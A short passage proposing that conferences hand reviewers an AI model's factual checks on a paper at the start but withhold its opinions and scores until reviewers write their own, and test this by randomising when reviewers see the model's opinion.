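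The more reviewing time a proposal saves, the less of their own judgement reviewers usually contribute. Conferences can reduce this tradeoff by treating a model's factual checks and its opinions differently. They could give reviewers a list of citations that don't support their claims, or of numbers that don't add up, at the start, since few reviewers would have checked these things and the list doesn't say whether to accept the paper. They would withhold the model's list of strengths and weaknesses, and any score, until reviewers had written their own. Lee's norm of asking what a tool is for would apply separately to the checks and the opinions. A conference could test the arrangement by randomising when reviewers receive the model's opinion.
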